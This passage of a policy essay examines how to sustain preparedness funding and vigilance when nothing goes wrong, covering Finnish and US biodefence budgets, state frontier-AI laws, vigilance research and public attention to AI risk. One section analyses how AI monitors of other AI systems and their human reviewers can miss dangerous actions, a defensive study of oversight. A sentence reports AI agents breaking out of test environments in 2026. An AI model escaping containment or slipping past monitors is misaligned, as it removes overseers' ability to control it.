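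Finland split the agency's finances under a law that took effect in April 2026. The ordinary state budget now pays its running costs, about €25 million a year, while the fund still pays for preparedness itself. The fee should raise about €66 million in 2026. According to the power distributor Caruna, the government increased the fee on electricity because income from fuel is falling. An earmarked tax can therefore decline for reasons unrelated to the danger, and someone then has to argue for it again. If the budget for running costs shrinks in the next quiet period and the fund does not, that would be better evidence for earmarking than any comparison with Sweden.

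### American biodefence

Governments are almost the only buyers of smallpox drugs, so companies have little reason to develop them. Project BioShield was meant to guarantee those companies a customer. In 2003 Congress set aside $5.593 billion for purchases over fiscal years 2004 to 2013, and in 2004 it passed the law that governed the spending. Any later Congress could take the money back.

By March 2011, later Congresses had removed $1.176 billion, or 21%, of Project BioShield's original funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011). By December 2012, the total removed was $2.078 billion, or 37%. The remaining money came to about $350 million a year.

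Much of the money Congress took from BioShield still went towards protection against disease, including pandemic flu preparations, basic research and drug development. Some of this was probably an improvement, because BioShield generally paid only on delivery and small companies struggled to survive until then. In 2006 the government cancelled BioShield's largest contract, worth $877.5 million, after the company VaxGen missed a deadline for a new anthrax vaccine. Congress then created an agency to fund the development stage, and BioShield money helped pay for it.

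When the ten years ended, Congress returned to yearly appropriations. It had authorised $2.8 billion for the next five years, or $560 million a year, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress appropriated $255 million for the first year, 2014. The Congressional Research Service warned that the change could complicate long-term planning, and Gizmodo reported that some companies said advance funding had made it easier to justify investing. Yearly votes made the funding less predictable but did not reduce it in the long run. By 2019, Congress was providing more than $700 million a year.

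The Prevention and Public Health Fund had a stronger guarantee in law, but Congress still cut it. The health reform of 2010 created the fund as a permanent appropriation that would rise from $500 million in 2010 to $2 billion a year from 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund*. In February 2012 Congress cut it by $6.25 billion over nine years to help pay for other measures, including postponing a large cut in what Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, paid doctors. After that, the fund was due $1 billion in 2015 instead of $2 billion. Congress has changed the fund five times, reducing it overall, according to *An Ounce of Prevention (and Public Health Fund)* by ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

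This fund's permanence may have made it a target for cuts. American budget rules count a cut to permanent spending as a saving over many years, and Congress can use that saving to pay for something new. The fund also had no income of its own, and its legal purpose, "prevention, wellness, and public health activities", was so broad that few people could have said what would stop working if it lost a billion dollars.

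### What the lasting arrangements share, and what they cost

| | Own income | Scheduled review | Legal standard that triggers action | Organised supporters | Narrow, measurable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch flood protection | Water-board taxes, for about half of dike strengthening | Every 12 years for dikes, six for the strategy | Yes | Water boards | Yes |
| Finnish supply fund | Energy fee | No fixed date | No | The agency and companies that plan with it | Partly |
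| BioShield, 2004–2013 | No, but ten years' money in advance | The funding's end date | No | Drug companies | Yes |
| Prevention Fund | No | No | No | Health groups with varied aims | No |

The Prevention Fund has the fewest of these features and fared worst, while Dutch flood protection has all of them. We can't tell from four cases which feature made the difference, and the Dutch have an extra motive, since about a quarter of their country lies below sea level. But the land was just as low before 1953, and the Dutch already had water boards and earmarked taxes then. Probability standards and scheduled inspections came later, which makes them the most promising features to copy, though the Netherlands was also much richer by then.

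Organised supporters matter because they notice cuts that the public doesn't, but they also have their own interests. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half the yearly budget of the American medical stockpile had gone on anthrax vaccine from a single company, Emergent BioSolutions. The stockpile ran short of masks in 2020. BioShield had also concentrated on the dangers that had frightened Americans after 2001, which were smallpox, anthrax and botulism. Arrangements that keep politicians from cutting funds once they forget a risk can also make it harder to redirect the money when people learn something new.

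A broad purpose avoids that problem but makes waste harder to detect. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that the supply agency had interpreted its task more broadly than the law defined it. The auditors doubted, for example, that the authorities' radio network should automatically receive money from the fund. They also found the funding too opaque for them to judge whether it was sustainable.

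Rigid commitments can leave large bills for later generations too. The Dutch built hundreds of bridges, locks and flood defences between the 1950s and the 1970s, and the government has told parliament that many now need renewal at about the same time (1848.nl, *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds*, 2026). Verdaas also argues that better water engineering won't be enough and that people will have to use land differently, but dike standards don't determine which farms should change their crops.

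Of these features, a scheduled review is the best remedy for rigidity, provided the precaution continues during the review. BioShield's funding expired on a fixed date, so its supporters had to secure it again. A Dutch review can change the strategy, but the duty to meet the standard remains in force even if the reviewers can't agree.

### Which of these features do the new AI laws have?

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI developers. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

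| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Developers pay for oversight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled official review | Yearly advice on the law's definitions, from 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from 2028 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from 2029 |
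| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Safety standard that forces action | No | No | No |

The funding rules in New York and Illinois are the closest to the Dutch and Finnish models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers share the full cost of administering the law, a job given to an office in the state's financial regulator. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* charges developers in the same way. A state short of money would save little by closing either programme. But the cost falls on a handful of powerful companies, while Finland spreads its fee over everyone who uses electricity. Those companies have more reason to fight the law, and officials who deal with so few of them may come to share their view of the risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*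 (2025), from a database of AI laws, shows no such fee in California, so oversight there has to compete for money in the state budget.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep a current disclosure statement on file to operate there. The statement expires after two years in New York and one year in Illinois, so developers must renew it to keep their permission to operate. However, it mostly covers ownership and contact details, and renewing it doesn't require proof of safety.

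Illinois's yearly audit is the feature most likely to matter in quiet years. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the other two states have no similar requirement. The states' reports on safety incidents may be nearly empty if little goes wrong, and legislators could take that as a reason to repeal the law. An auditor can find that a company skipped its own tests even when no harm followed. Audits will also create firms and specialists with an interest in keeping the requirement. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, which may encourage leniency, although the bill bars other financial ties between them and payments that depend on the result.

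The audit checks whether a company has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own plan, but not whether its models meet a public safety standard, because none of the three laws sets one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 does not prescribe standards for what developers disclose. Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they can change their plans if they publish a justification within 30 days. A company under competitive pressure could loosen its plan every year and still pass every audit.

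The fines for breaking the plan are also fairly low. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in all three states, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company large enough to face it. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each in New York and Illinois. None of the three laws requires a developer to stop using or releasing a model that fails an assessment.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can yet measure an AI model's safety as engineers measure a dike's. Engineers can estimate the water level expected once in 10,000 years, which a dike should withstand, though even that estimate is uncertain. The laws define some things precisely, such as the amount of computing power that makes a model a "frontier model", but that number may soon be a poor guide to danger. California reviews its definitions every year to catch this, but the state's technology department can only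 recommend changes, so legislators would still have to find time to pass them.

State legislators can repeal these laws, and Congress could override all three at once. SB 53 already includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That power could provide the trigger for action that the state laws lack, if officials were still willing to use it after years without an accident.

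## How can staff stay alert when nothing goes wrong?

Staff stay more alert when their work regularly gives them something to find. People who watch for an event that almost never happens start to miss it, and trying harder doesn't help much. Some organisations therefore plant artificial threats, run constant drills, collect reports of small mistakes or bring in outside inspectors. Experiments support planting threats, at least when the real threats resemble the planted ones. The evidence for the other methods comes mostly from organisations with good safety records, which may have been safe for other reasons.

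### How attention fails

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well its radar operators worked. Mackworth built a clock face with a pointer that moved one step a second. About 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and volunteers had to press a button when they saw it happen. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, then got only slightly worse over the rest of the two-hour test. Half-hour breaks prevented the decline, and so did telling volunteers whether they had caught each jump. The RAF shortened its operators' shifts.

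More varied work may tire people less quickly. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) found that screeners in a laboratory kept up their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study, screeners' detection rate fell during a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute.

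Rarity seems harder to overcome than tiredness. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed bags.

| Share of pictures with a target | 50% | 10% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets missed | 7% | 16% | 30% |

In a later experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes, so some of these misses were hasty button presses. But professionals miss rare targets too. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners were better at finding banned items when a set of images contained many of them, and remained better in the next set, where such items were rare again.

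People are even more likely to miss items that are extremely rare. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most such misses to drifting attention, based on tests with 60 people.

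All these experiments lasted minutes or hours. They can't show how well someone would watch for a reactor accident over 30 years, though that person would probably not do better than the participants.

### Planting artificial threats

Most airports try to keep screeners alert by showing them fake threats. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. The software also records each screener's score, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low.

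Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students looking for a letter T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with known targets into a run of 250, students found more of the real Ts and raised no more false alarms. Most earlier attempts to help people find rare targets had failed, including filming the searchers, making them wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

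However, when students had to look for two different letters, they improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that they didn't inspect more of each display. Planted threats seem to teach people what to look for without making them more careful in general, so they may help little against a new kind of threat.

The best field evidence comes from a European airport where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million artificial threats in four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared the screeners' scores at detecting these threats with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners with better scores also did better in the covert tests, but they found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they found of the artificial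 ones. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognise the images.

Some of the images also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one in six, such as a bomb lying at a different angle from everything else in the tray. But they estimate that correcting the misaligned images would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

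Neither study compared airports with and without the software, so although they show that the scores are meaningful, they don't measure how much the software improves security. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who learns that a bag contains no artificial threat may wrongly assume it contains no threat at all.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

An aircraft carrier's flight deck is crowded with fuel, bombs and moving jets, and much of the crew is young and inexperienced. Almost everyone on board leaves within about forty months. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines why such ships had so few serious accidents.

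Aircraft carrier crews stay alert partly through constant checking. Before each landing, they must set four engines to match the aircraft's weight and speed, so that the cables across the deck stop it safely. As many as a dozen people listen as the crews call out the settings, and experienced listeners react at once to anything unusual. After 250,000 such landings, with about a million separate settings, the USS Enterprise had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flights if they see a danger, and faces no penalty for being wrong. At Thiokol, by contrast, engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe.

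Rochlin and colleagues thought high turnover on aircraft carriers helped keep crews alert. Newcomers question routines, and nearly everyone is learning one job while teaching another. Newcomers may weaken a town's memory of past floods, but on a carrier, long-serving petty officers stay in the fleet and pass on what they know. Passing on that knowledge takes time and money. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly rose.

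Air traffic controllers leave a wide margin for error by keeping aircraft several miles apart. Pilots repeat instructions aloud so that controllers can catch mistakes. When a controller gets busy, colleagues often come over to watch for conflicts the controller might miss.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event" because people keep making small corrections and, as a result, nothing happens. The preparedness paradox therefore applies to an ordinary working day as well as to a pandemic. Anyone who sees only the uneventful result may conclude that the job needs fewer people.

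Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later listed five habits of high-reliability organisations. Their staff look for small failures, resist simple explanations, watch what happens on the front line, prepare to recover from errors, and let the person who knows most decide. *High-Reliability Health Care* adds that such organisations are never satisfied by months or years without an accident.

This research has the opposite weakness to studies of disasters. Researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so they can't tell how many others had the same habits and still failed. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but better aircraft and redesigned flight decks explain some of the fall. *Organizing for Reliability* makes clear that the researchers studied parts of organisations rather than whole ones, and good habits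 in one part need not spread to the others. The Enterprise itself ran aground off San Diego during a demanding exercise in the 1980s.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even careful staff can't make some systems safe. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, so staff need freedom to improvise. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads too fast for improvisation, so staff must follow strict central rules. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control at once, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide that for long. Defenders of high-reliability theory reply that crews on aircraft carriers switch between the two kinds of control as conditions change.

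The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No accident had caused a nuclear explosion, so this should have been an easy case for the optimists, but Sagan found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm rang at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had mistaken a test tape for a real attack while a satellite was passing overhead.

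Safety measures helped to cause both scares, which is why Sagan doubted that adding more backups always makes a system safer. The test tape also shows that planting artificial threats is risky if staff can't quickly find out that the threats aren't real.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. According to *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), the wider debate ended in deadlock, possibly because the two sides were discussing different kinds of system. The theories are easier to reconcile if good habits make accidents rarer without ruling them out.

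### Making small failures visible

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, asked pilots to report their errors, but many didn't trust the agency that could punish them. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. People have sent more than two million reports, which give safety staff something to study even in years without a crash. Because reporting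 is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a problem is.

Somebody also has to examine the records of near misses. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board searched existing data covering a little over three years. It found 15,214 occasions when helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other, 85 of them extremely close. The FAA already had access to the data. The board could say so publicly because it has been independent of the transport department since 1975. But it can only recommend changes, so its influence depends on publicity and on others' willingness to act.

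### Peer pressure in nuclear power

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could close every plant. INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams include staff from other companies, who know the work but are not used to how that plant does it.

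INPO grades plants from 1 to 5 and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, who don't want their peers to see them at the bottom of the list. Poor grades can also raise a company's insurance costs. INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, but if managers still don't act, it can go to the company's board, and ultimately to the government regulator.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the operating company's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994),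 argues that INPO's peer pressure worked partly because companies feared the regulator.

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. Every plant joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and outsiders can't check its grades against later accidents because the grades are confidential. INPO's visiting teams missed the acid damage at Davis-Besse, which had been growing for years before workers found it in 2002.

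### Six nuclear warheads

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. All should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real nuclear ones. The crews who collected, moved and loaded the missiles should each have checked them, but did not. A member of the flight crew checked only the side with the dummies. Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for a day and a half. During that time, the bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the required guards, flew to Louisiana the next day and waited there for about nine more hours.

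The Air Force's investigation found that adherence to weapons-handling standards had eroded at both bases. In 2008, a Defense Science Board task force under Larry Welch, a retired general, traced the problem to a marked decline in the military's attention to its nuclear mission since the end of the Cold War. It reported that lower-ranking officers were now in charge and that nuclear work was mixed in with other duties. The rules required several checks, any one of which could have prevented the mistake, but if each crew expects the others to have checked, several checks can protect little better than one.

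Even after the scare, the same bomb wing failed a nuclear security inspection in May 2008. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had been involved in cheating on monthly knowledge tests. Commanders had treated perfect scores as necessary for promotion, and this rewarded officers for looking alert. Airports that reward screeners for their scores on artificial threats run a similar risk.

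### When a machine does the watching

People who oversee a reliable automatic system check it less, which psychologists call automation complacency. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. Volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the engines did well in either case, so the problem seems to arise when people have other work to do.

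Checking a reliable machine less often can be a sensible way to divide one's time, but it becomes complacency when people check less than the machine's record justifies. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's safety driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency. Months earlier, the company had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

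The same problem arises when one AI system monitors another. Using an AI monitor makes sense because it doesn't get tired and can read far more than any human team, but the people who review its alarms will mostly see false ones. Suppose one in 100,000 actions by AI systems is dangerous, and the monitor flags 99% of the dangerous actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million actions, it sends reviewers 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 1% of what they see is dangerous. If they miss 30% of the dangerous actions, as Wolfe's volunteers did when targets were equally rare, they will stop only 69 of the original 100.

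Planting about 1,000 known cases among the alarms would raise the dangerous share to 10%. If reviewers then missed 16%, as the volunteers did, they would stop about 83. These numbers are only illustrative, since reading a record of an AI's actions is not much like searching a bag. The planted cases would have to vary a lot, because Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planted cases help people find similar ones.

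None of this covers the dangerous actions that the monitor never flags. To find those, somebody has to check a sample of the actions it approved, which will look like a waste of time in most years. A second AI monitor could do some of this checking, but it may miss the same things if it resembles the first. People may keep checking more carefully if they have seen the monitor fail. In an experiment published in 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had seen a diagnostic aid make mistakes during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards.

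People decide how suspicious an action must be before a monitor raises an alarm. After years of false alarms, they may raise that threshold to save reviewers' time, and the monitor will stop reporting less suspicious actions.

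## Has attention to AI risk followed the cycle so far?

Attention to AI risk has only partly followed the cycle. Americans' fear that AI could end humanity fell between early 2023 and late 2024, then mostly recovered by mid-2025, but their general concern about AI jumped in 2023 and stayed high. Governments have followed the cycle more closely. They put catastrophic AI risk near the top of the agenda in late 2023, played it down in early 2025 and returned to it in the second half of 2026.

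### The surge of 2023

OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold over the next six months, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), and the coverage focused more on danger. Journalists also wrote more often about "AI risks" without saying which ones.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Eight days later the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics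 and nuclear war.

That July, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled for the AI Policy Institute agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that the share of people in Britain who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten percentage points after six years of tracking.

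Governments acted within months. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. Two days later Britain opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States both announced new AI safety institutes that week.

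### How far did attention fall?

Google searches about extinction from AI had dropped back before the end of 2023. Public concern, as measured by polls, changed more slowly. When YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults in April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By November, YouGov put the figure at 43%. A year later it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov (2025) found that it then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

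Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, all adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More concerned than excited, under 30 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
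| Concerned that AI will end the human race | – | – | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | – |

The ten-point fall in fear of extinction is too large to be sampling error, since the later polls have a margin of error of about four points. But general concern about AI hardly changed in the same period. Many people seem to have stopped worrying about extinction while remaining uneasy about AI.

Governments later turned away from AI risk. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Britain's new government had promised a law on powerful AI models that July but did not introduce one. When France hosted the next big summit in February 2025, it dropped "safety" from the title, calling it the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to discuss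 AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the United States renamed its own in June.

Public concern, however, was rising in those months. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. So governments can't have been following a decline in public concern. A new American administration, competition with China and the hope of attracting investment are better explanations.

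Lawmaking didn't follow the cycle either. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 state laws on AI in the United States in 2023 and 131 in 2024, though many dealt with narrower problems such as deepfakes. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor to the bill he had vetoed exactly a year earlier. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Two of the three state laws on catastrophic AI risk therefore date from 2025, when national governments were playing that risk down.

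Mentions of AI risk also kept rising in news coverage and company reports. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those containing both a word for AI and a word for risk. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, but the search would also count an article about a risky investment in data centres. Shen then compared the vocabulary of recurring topics with seven categories of AI risk, and no topic matched "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", the category closest to loss of control. The growth in coverage is therefore weak evidence that attention to catastrophic risk grew.

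The same caution applies to companies. According to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), the share of annual reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4.8% in 2022 to 9.8% in 2023 and 41.2% in 2025. Companies have legal reasons to list any risk that investors might later complain about, and a warning included one year is easy to repeat the next.

### Which institutions from 2023 survived?

| Begun in 2023 | What became of it |
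|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025; still tests new models |
| American AI Safety Institute | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Biden's executive order | Revoked by President Trump on his first day, in January 2025 |
| International summits | Continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, with less emphasis on safety |
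| Expert report on AI safety, commissioned at Bletchley | Published in 2025 and again in 2026 |

Peters and Hogwood distinguish three fates for an organisation created in a surge: a government can maintain it with the same task, replace it with a successor or terminate it. The two institutes fall somewhere between maintenance and replacement. Both governments kept the parts of the work that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, though Britain's institute gave up its work on bias and free speech. The new names are therefore weak evidence of neglect. Peters and Hogwood also point out that governments can change an agency's organisation and its policy independently.

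Only the executive order ended outright, and it was the one measure that had placed duties on companies. A president can revoke an order with a signature. The institutes also had not been established by law when they were renamed, so ministers could change them without asking the legislature.

Some of the 2023 effort survived in another form. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The state laws later made this a legal requirement for the largest developers.

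### The surge of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post announcing the resignation had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with earlier warnings. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days.

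Politicians from both American parties responded almost at once. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

Conditions favoured concern about AI more than they had in 2023. In July 2026 AI agents had broken out of test environments, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support ways of pacing development. Americans had also turned against data centres. By Lichtenberg's account, opposition first reached a majority in February and March 2026, and 77% of people in one survey worried about higher electricity rates. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter.

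The midterm elections in November gave politicians another reason to take positions on AI. A political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million to spend, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The Democrats' victory worried investors who expected slower data-centre construction, but voters had many other concerns, so the result doesn't show what they think about AI risk.

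Official attention was still high three months after Coxon's post:

- The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, mainly over harm to users, and California sued it in November over the July break-in.
- On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).
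- On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.
- On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027.

The investigations and lawsuits are the most likely of these to continue after news coverage fades, because courts and agencies set their own schedules. The other three are still promises or proposals.

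### Is the second peak higher than the first?

Two September polls found widespread concern that AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams reported the first in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

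Comparing these numbers with YouGov's 46% from 2023 does not show that fear has soared, because the questions were worded differently. More people will agree that AI could "potentially threaten" survival than that it will "cause the end of the human race". The 70% who endorsed the extinction statement in July 2023 were answering yet another question.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). If liberals make up about three in ten Americans and moderates' views haven't changed, national concern would be roughly five points higher than in 2023, a new but modest peak.

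Other measures give conflicting results. Coxon's post reached far more people than earlier resignations did, and American authorities are using legal powers against AI companies that they did not use in 2023. But only six countries signed the Paris Call, compared with 28 for the Bletchley Declaration. Pew's June 2026 figure is the same as its 2023 figure, though the survey came before the summer's incidents. Two peaks are also too few to establish a trend.

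The September surge seems to have barely changed people's overall judgement of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

### Which of Downs's stages fits?

The spring of 2023 looks like the start of Downs's second stage, except that the public was alarmed without being confident in a quick solution. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports Fox News polls in which 39% of respondents were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36% were in 2026. People who never expected a quick solution have less reason to be disappointed.

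Governments seem to have gone through the third stage, realising the cost, in 2024 and 2025, when they saw that cost as lost investment or a lost lead over China. The public shows little sign of having reached it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In addition, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Respondents lose nothing by saying so in a survey, though, and few have yet had to give up an AI tool they rely on.

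Fear of extinction fell in 2024, which resembles the fourth stage, in which some people push a threatening thought away. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI increased public interest in regulation, and similarly attributes this to psychological barriers to thinking about extinction.

The attention in 2026 looks more like the start of the main alarm than the fifth-stage revival that Downs's scheme implies, because more powerful officials are involved than in the 2023 surge. On this reading, 2023 was a false start, mostly among experts and governments. The public has not yet had to face the cost of reducing the risk, so the case does not yet test Downs's model.

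His three conditions for the cycle give mixed predictions. The first is that only a minority suffers from the problem. Few people have suffered serious harm from AI so far, but most expect some. Pew found that 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and Gallup (2026) found that 79% thought so for the next ten. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone. The condition is therefore met only if expected victims are left out, and they are more likely than present victims to keep the issue alive.

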